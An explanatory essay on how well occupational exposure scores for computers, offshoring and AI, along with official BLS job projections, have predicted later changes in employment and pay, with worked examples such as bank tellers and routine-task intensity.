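# How Well Occupational Exposure Scores Have Predicted the Effects of Automation on Jobs and Pay

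## What an exposure score measures and how a prediction from it can be tested

An occupational exposure score is a number that rates how much of an occupation's work a given technology could do or assist. Economists have built such scores, also called exposure indices, for computers, offshoring, industrial robots, machine learning and, most recently, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The scores can be used to rank every occupation in a labour market from most to least exposed, and journalists, companies and governments often read that ranking as a forecast of who will lose work.

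The people who build the scores usually claim less. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that even an up-to-date version of the most cited language-model score would be a signal and not a forecast. Still, a signal of job loss should have some relation to actual job loss, and several scores are now old enough to back-test, which means comparing them with what later happened.

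### From tasks to a number

Most scores start from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, skills and abilities of nearly 1,000 occupations. A task is one unit of work within an occupation, such as "prepare financial statements". O\*NET's *Task Ratings* cover 911 occupations and give each task's importance, relevance and frequency.

A researcher then needs a judgement about what the technology can do. Researchers can rate each task directly. For the 2023 language-model score, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Researchers can also start from the abilities a job requires, such as manual dexterity or persuasion, as Frey and Osborne did for their 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk. The judgements can come from experts or from AI models assessing themselves. Some researchers use job descriptions or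 records of chatbot use instead, according to *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the US economic research organisation Equitable Growth.

To see how the ratings turn into one number, suppose a town's permit clerks have five tasks, and a rater gives each task a 1 if the technology could halve the time it takes and a 0 if not.

| Task | Importance (1–5) | Rating | Importance × rating |
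|---|---|---|---|
| Enter applications in the register | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Draft standard letters | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer routine questions by email | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Inspect building sites | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle disputes with applicants | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | | 10 |

Weighting the tasks by importance gives an exposure score of 10/20, or 0.5. An unweighted average gives 3/5, or 0.6. A third rule assumes that a job is only as automatable as its hardest task, so it takes the lowest rating and gives the clerk a score of zero. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) applies a bottleneck rule of this kind to the small activities that make up each task. A task with four trivial text-writing steps and one step that a machine cannot do would average 0.8, even though the machine cannot do the whole task. The paper then combines the tasks by importance, as in the table.

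So the same ratings can yield 0.6, 0.5 or 0, depending on how the researcher thinks tasks fit together.

The clerk's score of 0.5 weights tasks by importance rather than time, so it does not mean that half of the clerk's hours are exposed. A clerk might settle one dispute a month and spend every morning on the register. Nor does the score mean that half of permit clerks will lose their jobs. Halving the time a task takes could be automation, where the machine does the work in the clerk's place, or augmentation, where it helps the clerk.

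A deeper worry is that the list of tasks may not describe the occupation well. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that their analysis would largely fail if tasks are not a valid picture of how people do most of the work in an occupation. Lund and colleagues note that such lists tend to leave out tacit knowledge, relationships, and the way one piece of work leads into the next.

### From a capable machine to a lost job

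*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models staffing decisions inside a firm, treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. An exposure score covers only the first, but a forecast of job loss needs all four. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that most AI exposure measures cover only technical feasibility and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt AI.

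Adoption alone involves several steps. *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters 2020) describes how the consultancy McKinsey tried to model them in 2017. Someone has to turn the technical capability into a product, the product has to cost less than the wages it saves, and firms then have to take it up. In McKinsey's model, an affordable product takes 5 to 16 years to reach half of its potential users. The resulting estimate of jobs lost worldwide by 2030 ran from 10 million to 800 million, a range so wide that it is hard to see what outcome would have contradicted it.

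After a firm buys an AI product, managers still have to decide who does what. If the exposed steps of a job are consecutive, the firm can hand them all to an AI system together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI does less of a job when the exposed steps are scattered among steps that need a person. Two occupations with equal scores can therefore differ in how much work AI takes over.

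Managers can also change which tasks a job includes. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians. If AI takes over the reading, the hospital might add oversight of the AI to the radiologist's job or hire a separate specialist to do it. Overseeing the AI is a new task, so it was not on any list that raters scored beforehand. Such new tasks offset some of the displacement (the loss of work to a machine).

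Finally, cheaper production can lead customers to buy more. That was a large part of what happened to bank tellers.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

In the 1970s, banks began installing cash machines, which paid out cash and took deposits, the most common parts of a teller's job. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) reports that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time selling services to customers they knew, especially small businesses. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor 2015) reports that national teller employment rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although tellers shrank as a share of the workforce.

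Urban teller employment fell to about 93% of its earlier level by these figures, although the case is often told as if cash machines had created teller jobs. Tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of branches grew by 43% (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Branches would have had to grow by 54% to make up the whole difference. Autor adds that bank deregulation encouraged some of the new branches, so cash machines were not responsible for all of them, and warns against treating the case as typical. The case does show that a machine can take over the central tasks of an occupation and the occupation can still employ many people three decades later.

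Teller employment did later fall, by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects 13% fewer by 2035. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the decline to mobile banking, arguing that the cash machine did a teller's tasks inside the branch, while the phone removed the reason to visit one.

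The evidence on bank branches mostly fits this explanation. *Where's The Bank?*, a Federal Reserve study by Adams and Sherlund (2025), found that the number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), links closures to places where households use digital banking more and readily move their money when interest rates change. It attributes the closures mainly to the low profit on such deposits, so phone banking is probably not the whole explanation.

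The history of bank tellers shows that the result of a back-test can depend on the year it ends. A 1980 score for exposure to cash machines would surely have ranked tellers near the top. That prediction would have failed a back-test ending in 2010 but would pass one ending in 2025, largely because of a technology that no rater in 1980 had in mind.

### The demand example

How many more branches banks open when a branch gets cheaper depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Differences in elasticity explain why the same exposure score can fit opposite outcomes.

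Suppose that half of an occupation's work now takes half the time. The labour needed for one unit of output falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it was. Suppose also that prices fall in step, to 0.75 of their old level. With a constant demand elasticity e, customers then buy 0.75^(−e) times as much. Employment is labour per unit times the number of units:

0.75 × 0.75^(−e) = 0.75^(1−e)

| Demand elasticity e | Change in quantity bought | Change in employment |
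|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | +33% | none |
| 2 | +78% | +33% |

The exposure, the technology and the time saved are identical in all three rows.

The example favours employment by assuming that the price falls as fast as the labour requirement. This happens only if labour is the sole cost, wages stay the same and competition makes firms pass every saving on to customers. If wages make up 60% of the cost and the rest stays fixed, the price falls only to 0.85. Employment at e = 2 then rises by about 4% instead of 33%, and the elasticity needed to keep employment unchanged rises from 1 to about 1.8.

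Employment has grown after some kinds of automation and shrunk after others. Power looms removed 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet Bessen notes that the number of factory weavers grew. Because each yard took only a fiftieth of the labour, output had to grow more than fiftyfold for this to happen. As farming became more productive, however, households spent a smaller share of their income on food, and Autor records that agriculture's share of the US workforce fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. A task-based score would correctly have been high for both technologies, but whether employment rose or fell depended on how much more cloth or food people wanted. The elasticity of demand also changes over time, so an estimate from a market's early growth may not hold once most customers have what they need.

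### Why one stubborn task can preserve a job

Averaging across tasks also assumes that automating one task does not change the value of the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which tasks depend on each other, called the O-ring model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, one bad step ruins the whole product, so making the other steps reliable raises the value of doing the remaining one well.

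Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to machines in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and a worker's quality on a task depends on the time spent on it. Imas sets out the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, and the permit clerk can illustrate it. Suppose the clerk spends a fifth of the day on each of the five tasks, and call the resulting quality of each task 1, so that output is also 1. If a machine takes over the three exposed tasks at quality θ, the clerk has half a day for each of the other two, 2.5 times as long as before. Output becomes θ³ × 2.5², or 6.25 × θ³.

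That is greater than 1 whenever θ is above about 0.54, so even a machine little more than half as good as the clerk would raise output, because the clerk can concentrate on inspections and disputes. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it can raise a worker's income while machines take over much of the job. They conclude that indices which add up task ratings overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

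The direction of the effect in this example is more believable than the size of the gain, which should not be taken seriously. The example assumes that quality rises in proportion to time without limit, but a clerk with more time would not settle disputes two and a half times better.

It is less clear whether the argument protects jobs as well as tasks. A town with ten clerks could give all the inspections and disputes to five of them and let the other five go. The tasks that are hard to automate still need people, but how many depends on how much of the service customers want, so the elasticity of demand matters here too. Jobs with few tasks have little protection. Imas compares a management consultant, whose many exposed tasks surround work that still needs a person, with a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. The driver can be at higher risk despite having a lower exposure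 score, because a firm has far more reason to spend $10 million automating a task if it is the last one that requires a worker.

The model also implies that firms may adopt several machines at once even when the machines improve smoothly, so years of stable employment in an exposed occupation are weak evidence that employment there will stay stable.

### Which outcome the score should predict

"Effect on jobs" can mean several things, and a score may predict one but not another. Employment, the number of people in an occupation, changes through hiring and through separations, which include quits, retirements and dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of teller jobs will fall by 44,700 over ten years, or about 4,500 a year. It also projects 26,800 openings a year to replace tellers who leave. Banks could therefore shrink the occupation that much without dismissing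 anyone, by leaving some of the vacancies unfilled. The people hurt would be those who never got hired, and a count of layoffs would not include them.

Unemployment is also a separate outcome, because a displaced worker who quickly finds other work adds little to it. Pay need not move in the same direction as employment either. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations whose routine tasks were computerized. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%; inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. The results differed because computers took over different kinds of tasks. When automation removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people qualify for it. When it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and it pays less. An average of task ratings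 does not distinguish between these two cases.

Automation can also change task content, the mix of work people do within an occupation. Bank tellers went from counting cash to selling services while their number hardly changed. Gans points out that payroll records can miss such changes entirely. Exposure scores may predict these changes best, since a score is essentially a claim about tasks, but fewer statistics exist to test those predictions.

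### Tests of a prediction

The easiest test for a score to pass is ranking, meaning whether occupations with high scores did worse afterwards than those with low scores. A score can pass this test and still be of little use for planning, because a ranking does not give the size or timing of the effects. Predicting those is a separate and harder test. The clerk's 0.5 does not include a number of jobs or a year, so a forecaster has to supply both using assumptions about adoption and demand that are not part of the score.

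A score should also improve on forecasts made from simpler predictors. If clerical employment was already falling for ten years before a technology arrived, any score that ranks clerks as the most exposed will seem to predict a continued decline over the next ten. A fair test first makes a forecast from information available without the score, such as the occupation's past trend, education level, pay and region, and then measures how much adding the score improves it.

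The remaining test is whether the score predicts outcomes in data not used to build it. A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing which occupations shrank will get a good fit almost automatically, so the same weights have to work for later years or for another country.

Even a score that passes all of these tests may do so for reasons unrelated to the technology. Researchers usually separate the technology's effect from other causes with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Suppose employment in highly exposed occupations falls by 4% in the three years after a new tool comes out, while employment in less exposed occupations rises by 1%. The estimated effect is −5 percentage points. A recession that hit both groups equally would not affect this estimate.

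The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. Researchers check this by comparing the groups in the years before the tool arrived. If a gap was already opening, that counts against the result. The check cannot rule out a shock that hits the same occupations at the same time as the technology, such as a rise in interest rates that stops hiring at software firms. Equitable Growth warns that most studies linking AI exposure to employment cannot separate the effect of AI from such influences.

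The estimate is also relative to employment in less exposed jobs. If workers who lose exposed jobs move into less exposed ones, employment rises in the comparison group, and the 5-point gap overstates the total loss of jobs in the economy. The gap understates that loss if the comparison group loses jobs too.

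## Routine-task scores and the spread of computers

By the 1990s, economists knew that firms and industries with more computers also employed more graduates, but they disagreed about why. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that because computers carry out instructions programmers have written in advance, computers can replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules. They called these tasks routine, and scores based on their work became the standard measure of exposure to computers.

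A task is routine in this sense if a programmer can write down the rules for doing it, whether or not it is easy or frequent. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line counted as routine because a programmer could specify what to do at every reading. Driving through city traffic counted as non-routine because in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for it, even though most adults can do it. Reading the handwriting on a cheque also counted as non-routine.

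Combining this distinction with the one between cognitive and manual work gives four kinds of task, and the hypothesis has a different prediction for each.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, calculation: computers replace people | Managing, legal writing: computers make people more productive |
| Manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting: machines replace people | Driving, cleaning: little effect either way |

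The prediction for routine cognitive work was the most novel. Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, but the new technologies of the nineteenth century greatly increased demand for clerks.

### A model of jobs and pay

Autor and colleagues put the hypothesis into a small model, in which output Q depends on routine labour L_R, non-routine labour L_N and computers C:

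Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

The plus sign means that computers and routine workers are interchangeable, so employers will pay a routine worker only what a computer would cost for the same work. The multiplication means that routine and non-routine work are complements, so an hour of non-routine work is worth more when workers or computers do more routine work. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production.

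If the price of computing falls by 1%, pay for routine tasks falls by 1%, and the ratio of non-routine to routine pay rises by 1/β percent, or 2% when β is one half. Some workers then switch to non-routine tasks, and computers more than make up for the routine work those workers did.

The hypothesis only requires that computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. That is enough to predict which way employment and pay will move, but not how far. Taken literally, the hypothesis cannot be right, because it implies that clerks' pay should have fallen as much as the price of computing power. That price had fallen more than a trillion-fold, and clerks' pay obviously had not.

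### Routine work from 1960 to 1998

Autor and colleagues measured tasks using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O\*NET. Examiners from the US Department of Labor had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales. The economists picked five of these scales to represent the kinds of task in their theory. They measured routine cognitive work, for example, by a rating of how far a job requires people to meet set limits, tolerances or standards.

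One of their tests comes close to a forecast. They calculated the routine share of the work in 140 industries in 1960, when hardly any had computers, and compared it with the industries' computer use in 1997. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ended up 19 percentiles higher in computer use. The relationship is statistically strong, but it accounts for only 10% of the variation between industries. The test also covers only the adoption of computers, not their effect on employment.

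The task ratings were ranked on a scale of 0 to 100, with the 1960 average at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, as workers shifted between occupations, the average fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive work and 4.3 points for routine manual work. It rose by 6.8 points for analytical work and 11.5 points for work involving management and communication.

The timing mostly supports the hypothesis. Both kinds of routine work were growing in the 1960s, and the later shifts away from them were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. But analytical and interactive work was already growing before computers spread, and non-routine manual work shrank in every decade, although computers should have little effect on it under the hypothesis.

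The paper's best-known estimate is that the model can explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. A 2001 draft by Autor and colleagues put the share at 30 to 40%. The general finding held after the revision, but the estimate changed too much between drafts to be relied on heavily.

### Routine task intensity

The 2003 paper had five separate task measures. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, combined them into a single score for each occupation, routine task intensity (RTI):

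RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

The routine input averages the rating for set limits and standards with one for finger dexterity. The manual input is a rating for eye-hand-foot coordination. The abstract input averages ratings for mathematics and for directing and planning activities.

Here is the calculation for two occupations, with invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
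|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerk | 8 | 1 | 4 | ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 4 = 0.69 |
| Bus driver | 3 | 8 | 1 | ln 3 − ln 8 − ln 1 = −0.98 |

The clerk is more exposed. But RTI measures an occupation's routine work relative to its other work, not the amount of routine work alone. If the clerk's manual rating were 4 instead of 1, the score would drop to −0.69, even though the amount of routine work would be the same.

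Because the formula adds one logarithm and subtracts two, an occupation with low ratings on all three task measures scores as more routine than one with high ratings on all three. Ratings of 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0, while ratings of 5, 5 and 5 give −1.6.

The choice of ratings is debatable too. Finger dexterity raises an occupation's RTI, on the assumption that jobs requiring it involve repetitive assembly, but Frey and Osborne treated it as an obstacle to automation in their 2013 score.

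### Job polarisation in the United States and Europe

Clerks and machine operators tend to earn middling wages. If computers replace them, employment should shrink in the middle of the pay scale relative to both ends, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

Autor and Dorn tested this by comparing 722 local labour markets across the mainland United States. For each area, they calculated the share of workers in 1980 who were in the third of occupations with the highest RTI. By 2005, areas that started with more routine work had adopted more computers, lost more routine jobs and gained more low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning, catering and personal care. Nationally, the share of working hours in service occupations grew by about 30% over the period. Autor and Dorn argue that service work grew because machines could not do it and customers did not want more goods in its place.

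An area with many clerks in 1980 may have differed from others in ways unrelated to computers. To address this, Autor and Dorn also predicted each area's routine share from its mix of industries in 1950, and the result held. However, because they compared areas with one another, their result does not show how many routine jobs the country as a whole lost to computers.

European data allow a test of the score on labour markets that were not used to design it. In *Explaining job polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) studied 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. They divided 21 broad occupations by average pay into four low-paid, nine middle-paid and eight high-paid occupations. On average across countries, the middle-paid group's share of hours worked fell by about 9 percentage points, while the shares of the other two groups rose. A model based on RTI and offshoring could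 explain much of this change.

In a 2011 version of the study, Goos and colleagues found that routine work mattered more than offshoring, and that shifts in demand towards different products reduced the effects of both, much as in the previous section's demand example. The effects of routine work and offshoring are hard to separate because many routine jobs are also easy to move abroad. In an online appendix, they report a correlation of 0.46 between RTI and their measure of offshorability.

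The European test also relies on American descriptions of jobs. The researchers applied US ratings to European occupations through a series of conversions between classification systems, which assumes that an office clerk does similar work in Ohio and in Portugal. *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) tested that assumption with worker surveys from 47 countries and found substantial differences within the same occupation. High-skill occupations, for example, involve less routine work in richer countries. The problem is probably smaller for studies of Western Europe than for studies that apply US scores to poor countries.

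Polarisation is also a stronger claim than the decline of routine work. Some evidence from Germany, Spain and Sweden shows employment shifting towards better jobs overall, without matching growth at the bottom. Office clerk and production jobs still declined in these countries. The score can therefore correctly predict which occupations decline even where the labour market as a whole does not polarise.

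### What happened to routine workers

The decline in routine employment came largely from fewer people moving into routine jobs. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, used the monthly US household survey to track moves into and out of routine work. They found that most of the decline since the 1980s occurred because unemployed people and people outside the labour force became less likely to move into routine jobs, and because routine workers became more likely to leave the labour force. These changes mattered most among young people, who in an earlier decade might have become clerks or machine operators. A rise in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed, which mass layoffs would produce, was not a main cause.

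Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, followed the same Americans from the 1970s to the 2000s. More able routine workers tended to move up into non-routine cognitive jobs, and less able ones into non-routine manual jobs. Wages grew more slowly for people who stayed in routine work than for people who stayed in other kinds of work. Those who moved from routine to manual jobs took a pay cut at first relative to those who stayed, but their pay grew faster over about ten years.

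Scotese found worse results from such moves among US workers without a college degree. Workers who left routine occupations for ones that rely heavily on general physical tasks took significant pay cuts, and these cuts have grown over time. Most moves into abstract work brought a raise. Neither study can show what a given worker would have earned by choosing differently, since people who move may differ from those who stay in ways researchers cannot observe.

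### The dispute over wages

The 2003 model predicts that both employment and relative pay in routine work will fall, but the evidence on pay is more contentious. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, objected that changes in an occupation's share of employment had little relation to changes in its pay, and that most of the growth in US wage inequality was between people in the same occupation. Occupational scores cannot explain inequality within an occupation because everyone in it has the same score.

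An occupation's average wage may be the wrong measure, because it changes when different people hold the job. If the lowest-paid clerks leave, the average clerk's wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. Cortes avoided this problem by following individual workers, and found that the pay advantage of routine work had declined.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, studied groups of people instead of occupations. They divided US workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and place of birth. For each group they estimated task displacement, the share of its work lost to automation. A group's figure was high if many of its members had held routine jobs in industries where labour's share of income then fell sharply. Task displacement accounted for 50 to 70% of the changes in relative pay between these groups from 1980 to 2016.

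An industry's labour share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as growing market power. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found the relationship after controlling for market power and the decline of unions. They also measured automation more directly, from the adoption of equipment and software, and found similar results.

This is good evidence that the loss of routine tasks lowered some groups' relative pay. It is weaker evidence that RTI can forecast pay, because the calculation requires data on which industries automated, and nobody had that data in 1980. It also only partly answers Mishel and colleagues' second objection, since differences between groups do not account for inequality among similar people.

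Some of that remaining inequality may still involve tasks. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel surveyed individual workers and found that tasks varied substantially within occupations and predicted pay differences between people with the same job. So the theory may explain more about wages than an occupation-level score can. RTI is a poor guide to a particular occupation's pay, since wages moved in opposite directions for Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks and inventory clerks.

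### How much of the fit is hindsight

Autor, Levy and Murnane published their classification after more than two decades of computerisation, and the RTI formula came later. When the researchers chose five scales out of 44, they already knew that typing and assembly jobs had declined. Autor acknowledged in 2013 that researchers have to "pick and choose among the plethora of scales available", with little to constrain the choice (quoted in Coelli and Borland, 2019, *Behind the headline number*).

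This criticism applies less to the theory than to the score. Autor and colleagues credit the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon with introducing many of the theory's ideas in 1960. The test on 1960 industries used the jobs of that time, and the European results came from other countries, although they covered years when polarisation was already visible.

The cleanest test of RTI uses data from after the score was created. While testing Frey and Osborne's score, Coelli and Borland found that US occupations with higher RTI grew more slowly between 2013 and 2018, but that RTI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth. Routine cognitive jobs grew slowly, by about 1%, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, routine manual jobs grew by about 11%, nearly as fast as non-routine ones.

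A forecaster using the RTI formula in 1980 would have done well at identifying the broad groups that later lost ground, but would have been wrong about inventory clerks and, for thirty years, about bank tellers. To predict the growth of service jobs, the forecaster would also have needed a separate theory of what customers want.

Forecasting is difficult partly because the tasks within an occupation change. Consoli, Marin and colleagues (2022), in *Routinization, Within-Occupation Task Changes and Long-Run Employment Dynamics*, combined the Dictionary of Occupational Titles with O\*NET to track US occupations from 1980 to 2010. A third of the decline in routine work took place within occupations, as people in the same job spent less of their effort on routine tasks. With a score fixed at the starting date, such an occupation still counts as exposed after its workers have moved to other tasks.

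The boundary of routine work has also moved. Software now reads handwriting, which Autor and colleagues gave as an example of a non-routine task in 2003, because machine-learning systems find patterns in examples and do not need a programmer to state the rules. Autor and colleagues knew that such systems were under development, but noted that they had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. RTI measures exposure to machines that follow written rules, so its record with those machines is not evidence that it can rank jobs by exposure to machine-learning systems.

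## The offshoring index and official job projections

Jobs can also move abroad without being automated. By the mid-2000s the internet let firms send office work to India and elsewhere, and the Princeton economist Alan Blinder built an index of which US jobs could be offshored. His index and the ten-year employment projections of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) are both old enough to test against what later happened to jobs. The BLS projections are free and cover every occupation, so an automation score ought to improve on predictions made from them alone.

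### How Blinder rated occupations

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, separated services that need physical presence from services that a worker can deliver electronically with little loss of quality. This differs from the distinction between routine and non-routine work, since a pharmaceutical scientist's job, for example, is hard to reduce to rules but fairly easy to move abroad.

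Blinder and a research assistant read the O\*NET descriptions of 817 occupations and asked up to three questions about each:

1. Does the worker have to be near a specific place in the United States? If so, the job is highly non-offshorable.
2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the work unit, as in a factory? If not, the job is highly offshorable.
3. If the worker does have to be near the unit, does the whole unit have to be in the United States?

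| Category | Index | Examples | US jobs, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | Data entry keyers, programmers | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | Most factory workers, credit analysts | 20.7 million |
| Non-offshorable | 26–50 | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
| Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | Child care workers, doctors | 92.6 million |

Within each band, Blinder set the exact number by judgement. Financial analysts got 76 and sales managers 26, mainly because sales and management depend more on personal contact. The numbers are only ranks, so a job at 80 is not twice as offshorable as one at 40.

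Blinder's index classes 22% of US jobs as potentially offshorable if only the top two categories are counted, and 29% if the third is included. These figures are the source of the widely repeated claim that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable. Blinder was looking one or two decades ahead and explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would actually move. He came close to a forecast, though, when he suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than BLS expected, because the index had almost no correlation with BLS's projected job growth for 2004–14.

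The ratings depended considerably on who made them. Blinder hired a human resources professional to rate the same occupations independently, and the two agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all in 73% of cases, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Blinder reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but applying the paper's formula to its counts gives 0.44. The national total looks more reliable than the ranking. *Alternative measures of offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) used a household survey and again estimated that roughly 25% of jobs were offshorable. It found no systematic effect of offshorability on wages or layoffs.

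### What happened to the offshorable jobs

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's index to about a decade of census data on 414 occupations. Occupations with high scores grew no more slowly than those with low scores, whether or not Ozimek weighted them by size. Working from home, however, rose most in the occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable. The overall share of Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, a freelancing platform that profits from remote work, but its employment and home-working data come from the Census Bureau.

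Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, found a weak relationship between offshorability scores and job growth, whereas Ozimek found none. An average of Blinder's index and a similar one accounted for 6.5% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed between 2010 and 2019. Routine work also scores higher on the other index, so some of that 6.5% may have little to do with offshoring.

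Occupations near the top of the index fared very differently. Programmers, actuaries and statisticians were among the ten most offshorable in a list published by PRB, a population research organisation. Handel (2022), in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, a study for BLS, reports that between 2008 and 2018 the number of programmers fell by 41%, while actuaries grew by 27% and statisticians nearly doubled. Offshoring probably contributed to the fall in programmers, but jobs for software engineers who write applications, which Blinder had also rated as offshorable, grew by 83%.

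Blinder's index seems to have measured whether people can do a job remotely. The mistake was to expect that US workers in such jobs would lose out, when many of them began working from home.

Ozimek's test is limited because it measures job growth rather than offshoring, and firms can send work abroad while still hiring at home. US customer service jobs grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018 even as firms moved much more of that work overseas. The test also ended in 2017, while the two decades Blinder had in mind run until 2027, so it could not have detected later offshoring. *American Companies are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (Munyikwa, Simon and colleagues, 2025) has since reported the kind of movement Blinder expected.

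### How BLS makes its projections

BLS first projects the labour force and the size of the economy, then the output of each industry and how many workers each industry will need. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations, using a table of each occupation's share of employment in each industry.

Reservation and ticket agents, for example, made up 13.9% of airline workers in 2019, according to Atalay. Suppose airlines employ 500,000 people and BLS projects 550,000 in ten years. If the agents' share stays the same, their number rises from 69,500 to about 76,500. If BLS analysts expect online booking to cut the share to 12%, they project 66,000 agents instead. An exposure score is mainly relevant to estimating the change in share. It cannot help predict the airline industry's growth, which matters just as much to the result.

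BLS assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace and that the economy will be near full employment in the final year of the projection. Its analysts research new technologies, but BLS describes itself as conservative in adjusting its projections for them and wants convincing evidence before it does.

### How accurate the projections were

For 2008–18, BLS correctly projected whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78% of the time. Some of that accuracy required little skill, because most occupations grow when the economy does. In Handel's data, 58% of occupations grew between 1999 and 2018, so predicting growth for every occupation would have been right 58% of the time. BLS was right only 52% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole. It also overestimated average growth, projecting 10.1% when the actual figure was 6.7%, mainly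 because the recovery from the 2007–09 recession was unusually slow.

BLS compares its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its current share of employment. The errors in the shares of all detailed occupations add up to 14.7 percentage points for BLS and 15.8 for the naive forecast, so BLS's total is 7% lower. In the most recent check, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, the totals are 19.6 and 21.1 points, again a difference of about 7%.

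The BLS projections did better in Atalay's test, where they accounted for about 26% of the variation in how occupations' shares changed between 2010 and 2019, four times as much as the offshoring indices. Frey and Osborne's automation score accounted for 18.5%, and adding it to the BLS projections explained a further 8.3% of the variation. By this measure, adding an exposure score can modestly improve an official forecast.

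None of these comparisons shows whether BLS predicts better than extending past trends would. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* uses a fitted ten-year trend as the benchmark for industries and for the labour force, but not for occupations. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic write that BLS's occupational forecasts have added little to a linear extrapolation of past trends.

Handel's figures allow a rough check, since they include past, projected and actual growth for 26 occupations that writers on automation had named as threatened. Assuming that each occupation would repeat its 1999–2009 growth would have been more accurate than the BLS projection for 13 of the 26 and less accurate for the other 13. To show the pattern of errors, the table lists the four occupations that shrank fastest in 1999–2009 and the four that grew fastest.

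| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | BLS projection 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| Financial advisers | +87% | +30% | +30% |
| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |
| Paralegals | +40% | +26% | +14% |

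The previous ten years' trend predicted employment more accurately than BLS did for all four shrinking occupations, but less accurately for all four growing ones. BLS had projected that extreme changes would moderate. Rapid growth did moderate, but steep declines mostly continued.

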